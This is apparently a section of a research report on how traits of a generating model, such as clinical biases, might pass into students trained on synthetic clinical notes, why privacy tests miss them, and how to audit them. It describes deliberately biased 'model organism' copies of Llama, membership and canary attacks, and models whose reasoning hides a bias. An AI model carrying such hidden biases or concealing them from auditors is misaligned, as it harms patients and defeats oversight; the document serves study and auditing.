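Nobody has published a direct test of whether a clinical trait can pass through clinical notes that don't show it. Li's experiment used medical answers, but the trait it tested was a preference for cats. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes copies of Llama 3.1 8B that were each given one of three clinical biases: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. The team built these copies to evaluate tools for looking inside models and did not train students on their output, but the copies are public and could serve as teachers.

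An experiment with the dosage bias could work as follows:

1. Researchers take the biased model and a control model that they have fine-tuned on the same questions without the bias. Both models rewrite the same real notes, none of which mentions a dose or an Asian patient.
2. The same filter checks both sets. The researchers keep a note only if both versions pass, so that the filter can't leave the two students with different patients.
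3. They train one student on each set. They repeat this with copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a Llama model of another size and a model from another family, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning.
4. They give the students pairs of cases that are identical except for the patient's race, written in the same format as the training notes, and count how often each student chooses the low dose.

Let b be the low-dose rate of the student with the biased teacher and c that of the control student. The transferred bias is

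(b_Asian − b_other) − (c_Asian − c_other).

If the first student chose the low dose for 30% of Asian patients and 12% of others, and the control student chose it for 14% and 12%, the transferred bias would be 18 − 2 = 16 percentage points. Subtracting the control's gap removes any bias that the base model already had or that fine-tuning on rewritten notes causes by itself.

The researchers could conclude little from a single run. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the data affected transfer much more than the seed used in training, so the researchers would have to generate new notes for each run. Dang's three runs had a standard deviation of 25.6 points. With that much variation, the average of three runs has a standard error of 25.6/√3 ≈ 15 points, nearly as large as the effect in the example. Twelve runs would reduce the standard error to about 7 points.

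The test should also cover related behaviours. Work by Zhao and Zhong on related traits suggests that the student might become cautious about doses for everyone, or about other treatments for Asian patients, and a test of the exact bias would miss both. Biases that depend on the patient may transfer poorly, so it would make sense to run the same comparison with a teacher that reassures everybody, after deleting the reassuring sentences from its notes. Adding real notes in increasing proportions would show how much an ordinary hospital archive dilutes a trait, a question Vo and colleagues leave open.

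## What privacy tests measure and why they miss the generator's traits

A team that wants to share synthetic records usually has to show that they reveal nothing about real patients, mainly because of privacy law. *An assessment of synthetic data generation, use and disclosure* (Pilgram, Fineberg and colleagues, 2025) explains how the main laws apply. In the United States, synthetic records can fall outside the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) if they meet its criteria for de-identified information. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), training a generator on real records generally counts as processing personal data and needs a legal basis, but the records the generator writes may not be personal data.

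Few data protection authorities have published guidance on synthetic data, and there are no court precedents, so it is still unclear when synthetic records count as personal data. PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data in health-related research* describes a report that the British medicines regulator commissioned on this question. Teams therefore measure how much someone could learn about a real patient from the synthetic records. They don't measure the generator's stereotypes or its habit of reassuring patients, because these traits don't affect whether a record is personal data.

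### Distance to closest record

The simplest test looks for synthetic records that closely resemble real ones. For a synthetic record sᵢ and the real training records xⱼ, the distance to closest record is

DCR(sᵢ) = minⱼ dist(sᵢ, xⱼ).

For coded data, the distance usually combines the differences between numbers with a count of the categories that don't match. Suppose Robert Hale is a real patient in the training data and age is measured in decades. A synthetic record of a 60-year-old male smoker at triage level 2 differs from Hale's only by two years of age, so its distance from Hale's is 0.2. If the synthetic patient didn't smoke, the distance would be 1.2. For free text, a language model converts each note into a list of numbers, and the team compares the lists.

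A small distance between a synthetic record and a training record doesn't prove copying, because many real patients resemble each other. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pass mark. Testers set aside a holdout of real records that the generator never sees, and measure how far each one is from its closest training record. The synthetic data pass if their 5th-percentile distance is at least as large as the holdout's. For example, if the closest 5% of holdout records are within 0.3 of a training record and the closest 5% of synthetic records are within 0.4, the synthetic data pass.

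### Membership inference and attribute disclosure

Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a given person's record was in the training data. The attacker gives each person a score, such as the similarity between their record and the nearest synthetic one. Evaluators often summarise the attack by its AUC (area under the curve):

AUC = P(a random member scores higher than a random non-member).

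An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If two members score 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-members score 0.7 and 0.4, the member scores higher in three of the four member/non-member pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

Another common measure is the F1 score, which depends on how many of the possible targets are members. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, recommend comparing it with the score of someone who guesses without using the synthetic data:

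F_rel = (F − F_naive) / (1 − F_naive).

Suppose a fifth of the possible targets are members. Guessing that every target is a member has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.33. An attack with an F1 of 0.5 then has a relative score of (0.5 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25.

Attribute disclosure means that an attacker uses the synthetic data to infer something sensitive about a known person, such as a diagnosis. It can be measured as

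Δ = A_members − A_non-members,

where A is how well the attacker predicts the attribute. If the AUC of these predictions is 0.9 for patients in the training data and 0.6 for other patients, Δ is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if the values are 0.4 and 0.1, but then the predictions for members are worse than chance. For this reason, Pilgram and colleagues recommend setting a threshold for the members' value as well as for the difference.

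The non-member baseline removes whatever the data reveal about people in general. If synthetic records show that smokers have more heart attacks, an attacker can make a better guess about any smoker, whether or not that person's record was used. Pilgram and colleagues count this as general knowledge, not a breach of privacy.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of the process that generates the data, so it holds for every dataset that the process could produce. Let M be the whole process, and let D and D′ be two sets of real records that are the same except that one of them contains an extra record. The process is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible outputs,

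Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 1/n^1.1 as a typical δ for n records, which is about 3 in a million for 100,000 records.

Suppose Hale is the only lighthouse keeper among the hospital's patients, and that without his record there is a 1% chance that the synthetic data mention a lighthouse keeper. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding his record can raise this chance to at most e × 1% ≈ 2.7%. If ε is 8, the multiplier is about 2,981, so the formula allows almost any probability.

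Developers often achieve differential privacy with a training method called DP-SGD. At each step, it calculates how each record would change the model's weights, shrinks any change above a set limit, and adds random noise to the total. Further processing can't weaken the guarantee, so it also covers a student model trained on the synthetic records.

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If it covers single notes and Hale has 20, the limit for all his notes together can be as loose as 20ε. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore generally recommend treating everything from one person as a single unit.

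### Why the generator's traits cancel out

Suppose a generator adds a reassuring sentence to 40% of its notes, whatever hospital data it receives. The rate stays at about 40% whether or not a particular patient's record is in the training data. Differential privacy limits the difference that including the record makes, which here is close to zero. That difference would also be close to zero if the generator reassured every patient or none, so it doesn't show how often the generator adds reassurance.

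This becomes clearer if the formula shows that the output depends on the generator G as well as on the hospital's data. With δ = 0, differential privacy limits the ratio

Pr[M_G(D) ∈ S] / Pr[M_G(D′) ∈ S].

The same generator, with the same traits, appears in the numerator and the denominator. If it never uses the hospital's data, the two probabilities are equal for every S, so the ratio is 1 and ε is zero. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) call this case zero learning in *Phantoms and Disclosures*. GPT-4's sarcoidosis cases, nearly all of them in Black patients, would have an ε of zero for any hospital whose records GPT-4 had never used. Because the cases were invented without those records, a membership attack on them would do no better than chance, and the expected attribute disclosure would also be zero.

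A privacy guarantee of ε = 0 covers only the data the hospital supplied. *SynBench* (2025) warns that a language model may already have memorised supposedly private records during its original training, and the guarantee doesn't cover this leakage.

Traits cancel in membership tests for a similar reason. As a simplification, let a patient's score be

score(x) = g(x) + m · [x was in the training data],

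where g(x) is how closely the generator's output would resemble the patient anyway, m is the effect of training on the record, and the bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. If chance decides which patients are in the training data, g(x) has the same average among members and non-members. The expected difference between the two groups is therefore m, and the generator's own tendencies disappear from the result.

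Amin and colleagues use this comparison to audit synthetic text. In one test, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model on half of a collection of financial documents containing fictitious personal details. They found 763 matches between the model's output and details that appeared in only one document, with 492 from the training half and 271 from the half the model had never seen. They call the 271 phantom disclosures because the model produced those details without learning them from the documents. The halves were about equal in size, so roughly 271 of the training matches would probably have occurred even if the model hadn't trained on that half, leaving an excess of 221.

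One cause of phantom disclosures is the generator's tendency to produce certain kinds of data before it has seen any training examples, which Amin and colleagues call inductive bias. Subtracting the phantoms is correct for measuring what leaked from the documents, but it discards the evidence that is useful for studying the generator's traits.

A trait that comes from the hospital's notes can also go undetected. Suppose an AI scribe played down women's chest pain in 10,000 patients' notes. Removing any one of these patients would leave 9,999 with the same pattern, and a generator trained on the remaining notes would learn almost the same thing. Differential privacy is meant to preserve patterns that many people share, such as this one.

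Distance measures don't cancel traits in this way, since they compare the synthetic text directly with patient records. But they measure only resemblance, and a student model's behaviour isn't part of the calculation. Swapping "reports" for "describes", the kind of choice that can carry a hidden trait, would hardly change the distance. A clinical error can even improve the score, because a copy of Hale's record with the wrong age and smoking history would be farther from the original and more likely to pass.

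### Privacy leaks that the tests miss

These tests also miss some leaks of patient data. Yao and colleagues compared the distance test with membership attacks on more than 10,000 synthetic datasets from three older kinds of generator, trained on census and banking data. For each target record, they trained 1,000 generators, half with the record and half without it, and used their output to train the attack to tell the two groups apart. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and dataset, every synthetic dataset passed the distance test. Yet in most combinations, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a sizeable share of the targets, and for some it exceeded 0.8.

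Most of these targets were outliers, chosen because they were likely to be vulnerable. But when the team attacked all 1,000 records in one training set, the AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

One record shows why the distance test fails. It was the only one in its dataset that listed "Holland-Netherlands" as the person's native country. Generators trained on this record produced that value in 92% of their datasets, and generators trained without it never did, so anyone who saw the value could conclude that this person had been in the training data. But the synthetic records with the value differed from the original in so many other ways that they were not its nearest neighbours. A synthetic note about a 30-year-old lighthouse keeper with a broken wrist could expose Hale in the same way.

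Synthetic text can also reveal who was in the training data without copying whole phrases. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, planted artificial records, called canaries, among film reviews and news articles. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the result and had it write new reviews and articles. The attacker saw only this synthetic text and counted how often one word followed another. For words w₁ and w₂, this gives the estimate

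P(w₂ | w₁) = (C(w₁, w₂) + 1) / (C(w₁) + V),

where C counts how often a word or pair appears and V is the size of the vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along a canary shows how well it fits the synthetic text. The attacker then compared the result with the same calculation for four reference models.

The AUC reached 0.74 for film reviews and 0.68 for news when each canary was repeated 12 times in the training data. The evidence was in small shifts in how often words occurred together, so a search for copied phrases would have found little. In one test, at least half of the four-word sequences in a typical canary never appeared in the synthetic text, even when the model had trained on that canary.

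The conditions favoured the attacker, who had reference models trained on nearly the same data. A canary also had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as vulnerable through the synthetic text as through direct access to the model. The experiment did not include clinical notes, but repetition is realistic in a hospital, where clinicians copy text from one note to the next.

Rewriting real text carries a more obvious risk. Amin and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite six collections of text, telling it to leave out personal details and avoid copying exact sentences. In one collection, 116 of the 121 matching personal details came from records the model had rewritten, and five came from the holdout. For unusual newspaper comments, an attack that compared meanings instead of exact words reached an AUC of 0.93. A hospital that paraphrases its notes should expect similar problems.

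Differential privacy did much better in the same study. When the team fine-tuned a generator with DP-SGD at an ε of 10, their tests found no significant leakage. In the financial documents, for example, 15 matches came from the training half and 11 from the other half. An older canary attack still found a weak signal in one dataset, with an AUC of 0.56. So a formal guarantee that looks loose can still give useful protection, but ε alone doesn't show how much.

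Membership tests can also go wrong when some of the real records are machine-written. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, attacked the language model GPT-Neo 2.7B with a method that treats text as training data if the model assigns it high probability. With human-written non-members, the AUC was 0.66. When text from Llama 3.1 replaced them, the AUC fell to 0.20, so in 80% of pairs the machine-written non-member looked more like training data than the true member. Language models tend to assign high probability to each other's writing, so the attack detected machine text instead of membership. Of the five attacks tested, only the one that adjusts for how well a text compresses kept an AUC above 0.5 with every generator.

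A hospital could make this mistake without noticing. If its training notes were written before it adopted an AI scribe and its holdout notes after, such an attack could give the holdout notes higher scores and hide a real leak. The two sets need similar shares of AI-written text, so the hospital needs a record of which notes a scribe drafted.

Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues convened 13 privacy specialists to seek agreement on which tests to trust. The panel rated 11 recommendations over three rounds in 2024 and reached consensus in favour of ten, including one against reporting similarity measures on their own. It was uncertain about the eleventh, which proposed a relative F1 score of 0.2 as a starting point for deciding what is acceptable. The panel considered only tabular data, but its objections to averages and arbitrary thresholds also apply to notes.

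The panel also agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to zero, and that differentially private data need the same attack tests as any other data. Two of the 13 members were uncertain, mainly because they preferred to ask for small values rather than values close to zero. Ponomareva and colleagues are less strict, regarding values below 10 as reasonable and values below 1 as strong. Part of the disagreement is about purpose, since a bound can be useful even if a hospital can't use it to tell how likely a leak is.

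Even a sound membership test may measure the wrong risk. In one of the panel's simulations, the training set contained 1,000 of the 2,172 young people with HIV in Ottawa. Standard tests draw non-members from the same group, so the attacker already knows that every target has HIV, and a random guess that someone is a member is right 46% of the time. If the attacker instead wants to find out who has HIV among all 322,835 young people in the city, such a guess is right 0.3% of the time. The panel advises against using the standard test for the second kind of attack.

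### Whether stronger privacy increases dependence on the generator

The noise that protects patients also limits what a generator can learn from their records. A more private generator would therefore plausibly rely more on what it learned in earlier training, including stereotypes. This must be true when ε is zero, because the output can't depend on the hospital's data at all. For larger values of ε it is an inference, and it probably applies more to rare findings than to common ones.

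One way to publish a count with differential privacy is to add random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. An error of 14 hardly matters if a hospital has 9,000 women with chest pain, but it hides a count of three patients with an aortic dissection. A generator that learned only from these counts could correct the share of women in its records, but it would have to use its own estimate of how often dissections occur.

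The problem is harder for language models because they learn from far more than a few counts. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that noise can easily overwhelm the signal in complex data such as text. They add that privately fine-tuning a language model typically requires data from at least tens of thousands of people. Few hospitals have that many patients with any one uncommon disease.

Some private methods leave most of the writing to an existing model by design. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) compares DP-SGD with two of them. Aug-PE prompts a language model for candidate texts and uses noisy statistics from the private data to steer each new round towards texts that match that data. The other, from *EPSVec* (2026), measures the difference between the model's activations on private texts and on texts it wrote itself. It limits the size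 of this difference, adds noise, and adds the result to the activations whenever the model writes. The model's weights stay unchanged, so the model still supplies whatever the private data don't correct.

The difference that EPSVec adds is a steering vector, like the ones that can carry a preference for cats. It might even weaken a trait. If the hospital's notes contain less reassurance than the model's own writing, the vector could push the model to reassure less. *EPSVec* reports that its synthetic text closely resembles the private text in four collections, so the private data clearly have some influence. Still, a single overall direction can't convey every way in which a hospital's patients differ from the patients the model would describe on its own.

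Direct evidence is scarce. The Term2Note experiment compared several privacy settings, but it was too small to reveal a trend, and it measured how useful the notes were, not how biased they were.

A better test would fine-tune two generators with different known biases on the same hospital notes, at several values of ε. Suppose women make up 10% of chest-pain patients in one generator's notes before fine-tuning, 60% in the other's, and 45% in the hospital's. If stronger privacy increases dependence on the generator, the share of women in both sets of generated notes should be near 45% at a large ε and move back toward 10% and 60% as ε falls.

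### What LusoClin's privacy assessment supports

*LusoClin* (Lopes and Félix, 2026) is a recent example of how teams assess privacy in practice. It presents 54,518 synthetic notes in European Portuguese, a language with very little public clinical text. Lopes and Félix fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 1,000 Brazilian notes (SemClinBr) and 281 Portuguese neurology cases. They also put up to four of the Brazilian notes in each prompt as examples. The model could therefore have copied a note from its training data or from the prompt.

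To check for this, they compared 1,000 of the synthetic notes with the Brazilian notes, using the cosine similarity between the lists of numbers that represent two texts:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The similarity score is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.052 across all pairs of one synthetic and one real note, far below a threshold of 0.5 taken from a study of tabular health data.

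An average over all pairs can't detect copying, however. A thousand synthetic and a thousand real notes form a million pairs, so one exact copy would raise the average by less than 0.000001. Lopes and Félix also report that the real notes have an average similarity of 0.137 to each other. If all 1,000 synthetic notes were exact copies, each of a different real note, the average would therefore be about

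(1,000 × 1 + 999,000 × 0.137) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.138,

and the dataset would still pass easily.

Their second measure was the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point in either of two sets to its nearest neighbour in the other. They again averaged over pairs of notes and obtained 1.272, above a threshold of 1. Copies would also make up at most 0.1% of these pairs. The distance from each synthetic note to its closest real note would have been more informative, and a membership test more so, but the study includes neither.

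Lopes and Félix conclude that the dataset probably poses no privacy risk, and they may be right, because both source collections were already anonymised. The anonymisation is better evidence than the similarity scores, which show only that a typical synthetic note is unlike a typical Brazilian one. The privacy assessment doesn't measure what Llama 3.2 added to the notes, such as bias towards certain patients, or habits that a model trained on the notes might learn, and Lopes and Félix don't suggest that it does. They evaluated quality separately, found medical errors in some notes, and say that the dataset can't fully replace real clinical data.

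### Treating a pass as general clearance

Privacy tests are not designed to find a generator's traits, so missing them is not a fault in the tests. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues write that disclosure measures are neither intended nor able to measure the harm that releasing data can cause, and that assessing this harm calls for a broader ethical framework. It is a mistake to treat a dataset as safe for any use because it has passed a privacy test.

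This mistake is easy to make because privacy is often the main obstacle to using medical data, and passing a privacy test removes it. Ponomareva and colleagues write that suitably protected synthetic data can be used "relatively freely" for labelling, analysis and training other models. They are referring to privacy, and they separately recommend checking usefulness and fairness. A hospital manager who reads only the privacy report might miss this distinction.

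WashU Medicine lists a September 2025 *Nature* story headlined "AI-generated medical data can sidestep usual ethics review, universities say". If a project skips review because its records describe no real people, it may also lose a chance for someone to ask which model wrote the records and how well they represent women or patients with rare diseases. These questions matter just as much when every patient is invented, and arguably more, because the generator then determines more of the content.

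Good privacy practice can even make traits harder to investigate. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that after generating the data, a team can delete the generator or lock it away so that nobody can extract patient records from it. But if a student later starts reassuring patients who need urgent care, its developers may no longer be able to test the generator for the same habit.

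## Quality checks and behavioural audits

Developers usually check synthetic records for privacy, fidelity and utility. *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* defines fidelity as how similar the synthetic and real datasets are, and utility as how useful the synthetic data are for training a model on a particular task. Fidelity and utility checks can find clumsy text, wrong drugs and student models that fail on real notes. Finding out whether a student model has picked up its generator's tendencies requires testing the student's behaviour.

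### Fidelity scores

*Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models* shows how the usual scores work. GPT-4o wrote 249 notes on cleft lip and palate surgery, and the researchers compared them with 249 real ones in three ways:

- BERTScore compares meaning by matching each word with the closest word in the other text, taking context into account. The notes scored 0.86 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.
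- BLEU counts the short word sequences that two texts share. The scores of 0.14 to 0.19 mean that the wording differed a good deal.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often patterns occur, in this case sequences of three parts of speech. It was 0.06 to 0.08, where 0 means identical frequencies.

For two sets of frequencies P and Q with average M, the divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

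and it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that 1% of real notes mention a fracture and no synthetic note does. If everything else matches, the divergence is only about 0.005. A score of this kind responds to broad differences in style or vocabulary, but the complete loss of a rare finding hardly changes it.

Matching averages can also hide errors in the relationships between variables. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three language models summary statistics on 12 variables for patients with hip fractures and had each model generate 1,000 records. They checked the averages, which they had supplied, separately from the correlations, which they had not, because a dataset can have the right average age and average recovery without showing how recovery varies with age. They warn that statistical similarity doesn't establish clinical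 validity, analytical usefulness or privacy. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* similarly places statistical fidelity first among six layers between synthetic data and clinical value. The others are biological plausibility, clinical validity, performance of the trained models, generalisation to other hospitals, and effect on clinical decisions.

### Expert review

A clinician can recognise an unsuitable drug or an impossible sequence of events, errors that similarity scores mostly miss. In the cleft surgery study, a senior surgeon read ten synthetic notes for each of three procedures. Some operative steps were slightly out of order, and the notes imitated the dictation style of the surgeon whose notes had served as examples. The reviewer judged the notes acceptable overall, but had co-authored the study, knew the notes were synthetic and used no scoring guide.

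Thirty notes is also a small sample. If 2% of notes contain a certain dangerous error, a sample of 30 has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of including at least one of them. A reviewer would need to read about 149 notes to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. Even then, reading notes one at a time won't reveal a fault like the penicillin allergies in the NHS England example, which looked wrong only when many notes were examined together.

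People are also poor at recognising generated text. In *Evaluating the utility of large language models*, raters in an online survey did about as well as chance at distinguishing generated speech from the real speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They also agreed with each other less often than chance would predict. A high realism rating is therefore no evidence that a dataset is free of patterns introduced by its generator.

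### Testing on real data

The most informative utility test is to train a model on synthetic data and test it on real data. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* reports that a model trained this way predicted chronic kidney disease with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.73 for a model trained on real records. The paper considers this sufficient because the 4.1% loss is within a proposed limit of 5%. But guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so training on synthetic data reduced the model's advantage over guessing by 13%, from 0.23 to 0.20.

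Most studies of synthetic clinical communication test on held-out synthetic text instead of authentic text. Of the 13 case studies that Apartsin and Aperstein present, only one reports its main result on authentic text. In that study, GPT-4.1 wrote extra examples of risky medication questions for training, while the test questions came from real patients on a forum. In another of the 13, a system that ranks patients' messages by urgency reached 99.7% accuracy on generated messages, but a clinic can't tell from that figure how the system would handle messages from its own patients.

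Software trained on generated notes can score very differently on other generated notes than on real ones. In *Measuring the gap* (April 2026), Cornelius and Rinaldi had five small open-weight models write short clinical notes containing names, dates, addresses or contact details. They trained software to find these identifiers so that a hospital could remove them, then tested it on other generated notes and on real notes from i2b2. The table gives F1 scores after training on 20,000 generated notes.

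| Identifier | Generated test notes | Real clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 0.997 | 0.027 |
| Contact details | 0.998 | 0.103 |
| Dates | 0.945 | 0.430 |
| Names | 0.875 | 0.304 |

A hospital that relied on the middle column would release notes with nearly all the addresses still in them. Part of the problem is that the generated notes were a different kind of document, with two or three sentences each, while the real ones had about 60. Training on real text from another field didn't solve this either. Software trained on legal documents scored higher on addresses, at 0.225, but lower on the other three identifiers.

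Cornelius and Rinaldi then looked for a warning sign that a developer could calculate without labelled real notes. They compared 24 measures of drift, meaning the difference between training and test text, with the loss in F1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence of word frequencies had one of the strongest correlations, at 0.54, which means it accounts for about 29% of the variation in F1 loss. It could help a team reject an obviously unsuitable dataset, but it can't replace testing on real notes.

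A synthetic dataset can also work well for a task even when its individual records do not match real ones. Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025), in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, trained seven kinds of generator on 6,354 variants of 12 health datasets. They counted a generated record as a hallucination if it did not exist in the population the data came from. In the median dataset, 99.1% of the records were hallucinations, yet the largest estimated effect on the AUC of prognostic models was a loss of 0.0002.

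This is less surprising than it sounds, because a plausible patient counts as a hallucination if no such person exists, and with dozens of variables almost every new combination is unique. The variants also differed mainly in added variables that the prediction didn't need. The result shows that a dataset can produce a good prediction score even when hardly any of its records describe a real person. But the generators were statistical models for tables, not language models, so it doesn't show that invented sentences in notes are harmless.

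### Why a task score says little about other behaviour

A task score is a weighted average,

score = Σ wₖaₖ,

where wₖ is the share of test cases of kind k and aₖ is the student's accuracy on them. Suppose a triage model gets 95% of cases right, and 20 of the 1,000 test notes describe women with nausea and a dull ache. If the model gets all 20 wrong and stays at 95% on the rest, its score falls only to 93.1%. If the test contains no such women, their weight is zero and the score doesn't change at all.

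Behaviour outside the task never counts towards a benchmark score, which is how Epifano's models could keep their benchmark results while giving harmful answers elsewhere. Apartsin and Aperstein distinguish four levels of evaluation (text quality, clinical quality, dataset quality and usefulness for a task), and none of them covers a student model's behaviour outside its task.

### Judges from the same family

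A model judge works poorly if it tends to make the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes contain an error. A judge that misses 20% of them leaves 20 in the dataset. If the judge shares the generator's faults and misses 90%, it leaves 90, and the developer may trust the data more than before the check.

Judge models can also favour student models trained on text from the judge itself or from a related model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured this bias with a score that averaged 23.6% when the same model generated the training data and judged the result, 8.9% when the two models came from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series. A hospital that used GPT-4o both to write training notes and to compare student models could therefore choose the wrong one.

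Using a second model from the same family as an auditor helps a little. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), adding a same-family auditor raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% on factual questions that contained a misleading appeal to authority. An auditor from another family did better on three of the four biases tested. No single model was reliable on all four, and the best auditor depended on the bias, so it makes sense to test an auditor on known errors of the relevant kind before using it.

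### An audit for trait transfer

To find trait transfer, an auditor has to show that a dataset changed a student in a way that comparable data would not have. The audit could extend the proposed dosage experiment to any generator, in five steps:

1. Test the generator and the model it was made from on the same clinical and general questions. Any differences give a list of traits to look for.
2. Train three students from the same base model with the same settings. One learns from the generator's notes, one from notes by a neutral generator, and one from real notes.
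3. Give the students pairs of cases that differ in one patient attribute.
4. Ask them questions outside their task.
5. Repeat the training several times and compare the results across runs.

The neutral generator should be the same model without the suspected influence. If the developer instructed the generator to be warm with patients, the neutral version lacks that instruction. If someone fine-tuned it, the neutral version is the model before fine-tuning. Both generators should work from the same real notes used to train the third student, so all three students are trained on records of the same patients. The gap between the students of the two generators measures the trait, while the gap between the neutral student and the real-data student measures the effect of machine-written text in general. With a proprietary generator there may be no neutral version, and a comparison with a different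 model is harder to interpret.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) shows why the neutral student is necessary. Madl trained teachers to contradict users whether or not the users were right, and had a separate model judge their students' written replies. A student of a neutral, non-committal teacher produced 86% to 103% of the effect that the contrarian teacher's student did, because the judge could not distinguish contradiction from a failure to agree. Without the neutral student for comparison, the contrarian teacher's effect would have looked like successful transfer.

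Changing one attribute at a time keeps the cause of any difference clear. If an auditor changed Robert Hale's sex to female and also his age from 58 to 44, a lower triage level might be due to age. The auditor should also add a pair of cases with nausea and a dull ache, since Hale's case covers only textbook pain.

Zhao and Zhong's results suggest that the questions outside the task should also cover related traits. Amjith and colleagues saw the same shift to related traits when they tried to identify 30 students' traits from their answers. They ranked 30 possible answers by how much training had raised the probability of each. The teacher's trait came first for only five students. Students of an eagle-loving teacher, for example, shifted more towards "hawk" than "eagle". An auditor checking for false reassurance could also ask about unnecessary tests, pain relief and when to call an ambulance.

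### How many answers to collect

Suppose the auditor counts how often each student tells a patient with urgent symptoms not to worry. For true rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of answers needed from each student is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, the chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With less rounding, the square of their sum is 7.85.

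If the suspect student gives false reassurance 8% of the time and the neutral student 1%, then

n = 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.0099) / 0.07² ≈ 134.

If the rates are 3% and 1%, then

n = 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0099) / 0.02² ≈ 765.

The second difference is 3.5 times smaller but takes nearly six times as many answers to detect. These numbers of answers are slightly too low, because the neutral student would give false reassurance only once or twice in 134 answers, and the formula is rough for such small counts.

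Testing more traits also requires more answers. With 20 traits and a 5% false alarm rate for each, an auditor should expect one false alarm even if nothing has transferred. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per trait keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but raises the first sample size from 134 to about 255. Comparing gaps between men and women involves four rates instead of two, which roughly doubles the number of answers needed in each group.

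### Why more answers can't replace more training runs

The formula treats each student as fixed, but training the same model again on similar data can give a different result. If σ is the standard deviation of the true rate between runs, R the number of runs and m the number of answers per run, the variance of the average rate is

σ²/R + p(1 − p)/(Rm).

More answers shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited answers, the first term stays at σ²/R.

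Audit results can depend heavily on which student model is tested. Amjith and colleagues trained student models on the output of teachers that hated cats, then asked the students which animal they hated. One of three students named a cat in 60% of 250 answers, and the other two did so in 0.4% and 0%. An auditor who had trained only the first student would have estimated its rate with a standard error of about three percentage points and concluded that hatred of cats transfers strongly. Across all three students, the average is 20%, with a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Asking each student another 10,000 questions would barely change that error, because it comes almost entirely from differences between the students.

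The unit to count is therefore the training run. If each run gives enough answers to make the second term negligible, the number of runs needed per group is about

R = 7.85 × 2σ² / (p₁ − p₂)².

If rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points, distinguishing a rate of 8% from one of 1% takes about eight runs per group. Distinguishing 3% from 1% would take about 98 runs per group, which few hospitals could afford. Rates this low would probably vary less, however, so fewer runs might be enough. For comparison, the data attribution study described below used ten runs with 200 answers each.

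### Clinical models with planted biases

An audit method needs to be tried on models whose faults are already known. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues at Northeastern University did this with copies of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to have a sex, age or race bias. For each bias, they generated 1,500 training questions with the relevant attribute and 500 without it, so that the models would learn to be biased only when the attribute was present. They used several training methods and kept the 163 models that had learned the bias well.

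The auditor was another language model, Gemma 4 31B. It saw ten of a model's answers, including three to questions that could trigger the bias, and was told that the model might or might not be biased. It then had 15 turns to write its own clinical cases and question the model. A judge scored its conclusion from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the planted bias.

The auditor identified the race bias best, the sex bias less well and the age bias worst. The same order held for how often the models' written reasoning revealed the bias when they chose a biased answer, which was 79% of the time for race, 44% for sex and 9% for age. For example, a model might reveal race bias by saying that an Asian patient's genes could affect how the body processes a drug. An audit that relies mainly on a model's explanations would miss most of the age bias, which is a good reason to compare the model's answers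 across matched cases instead.

Tools for looking inside the models helped audits of the race bias, but one tool, which pushes a model's activations towards honesty, made audits of the age bias worse. It once led the model to write that a patient on valproic acid was taking lithium. The auditor spent an entire session on a supposed preference for lithium, and it did not test the effect of the patient's age in any of the three sessions. Without tools, the auditor used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, so a more persistent auditor might do better.

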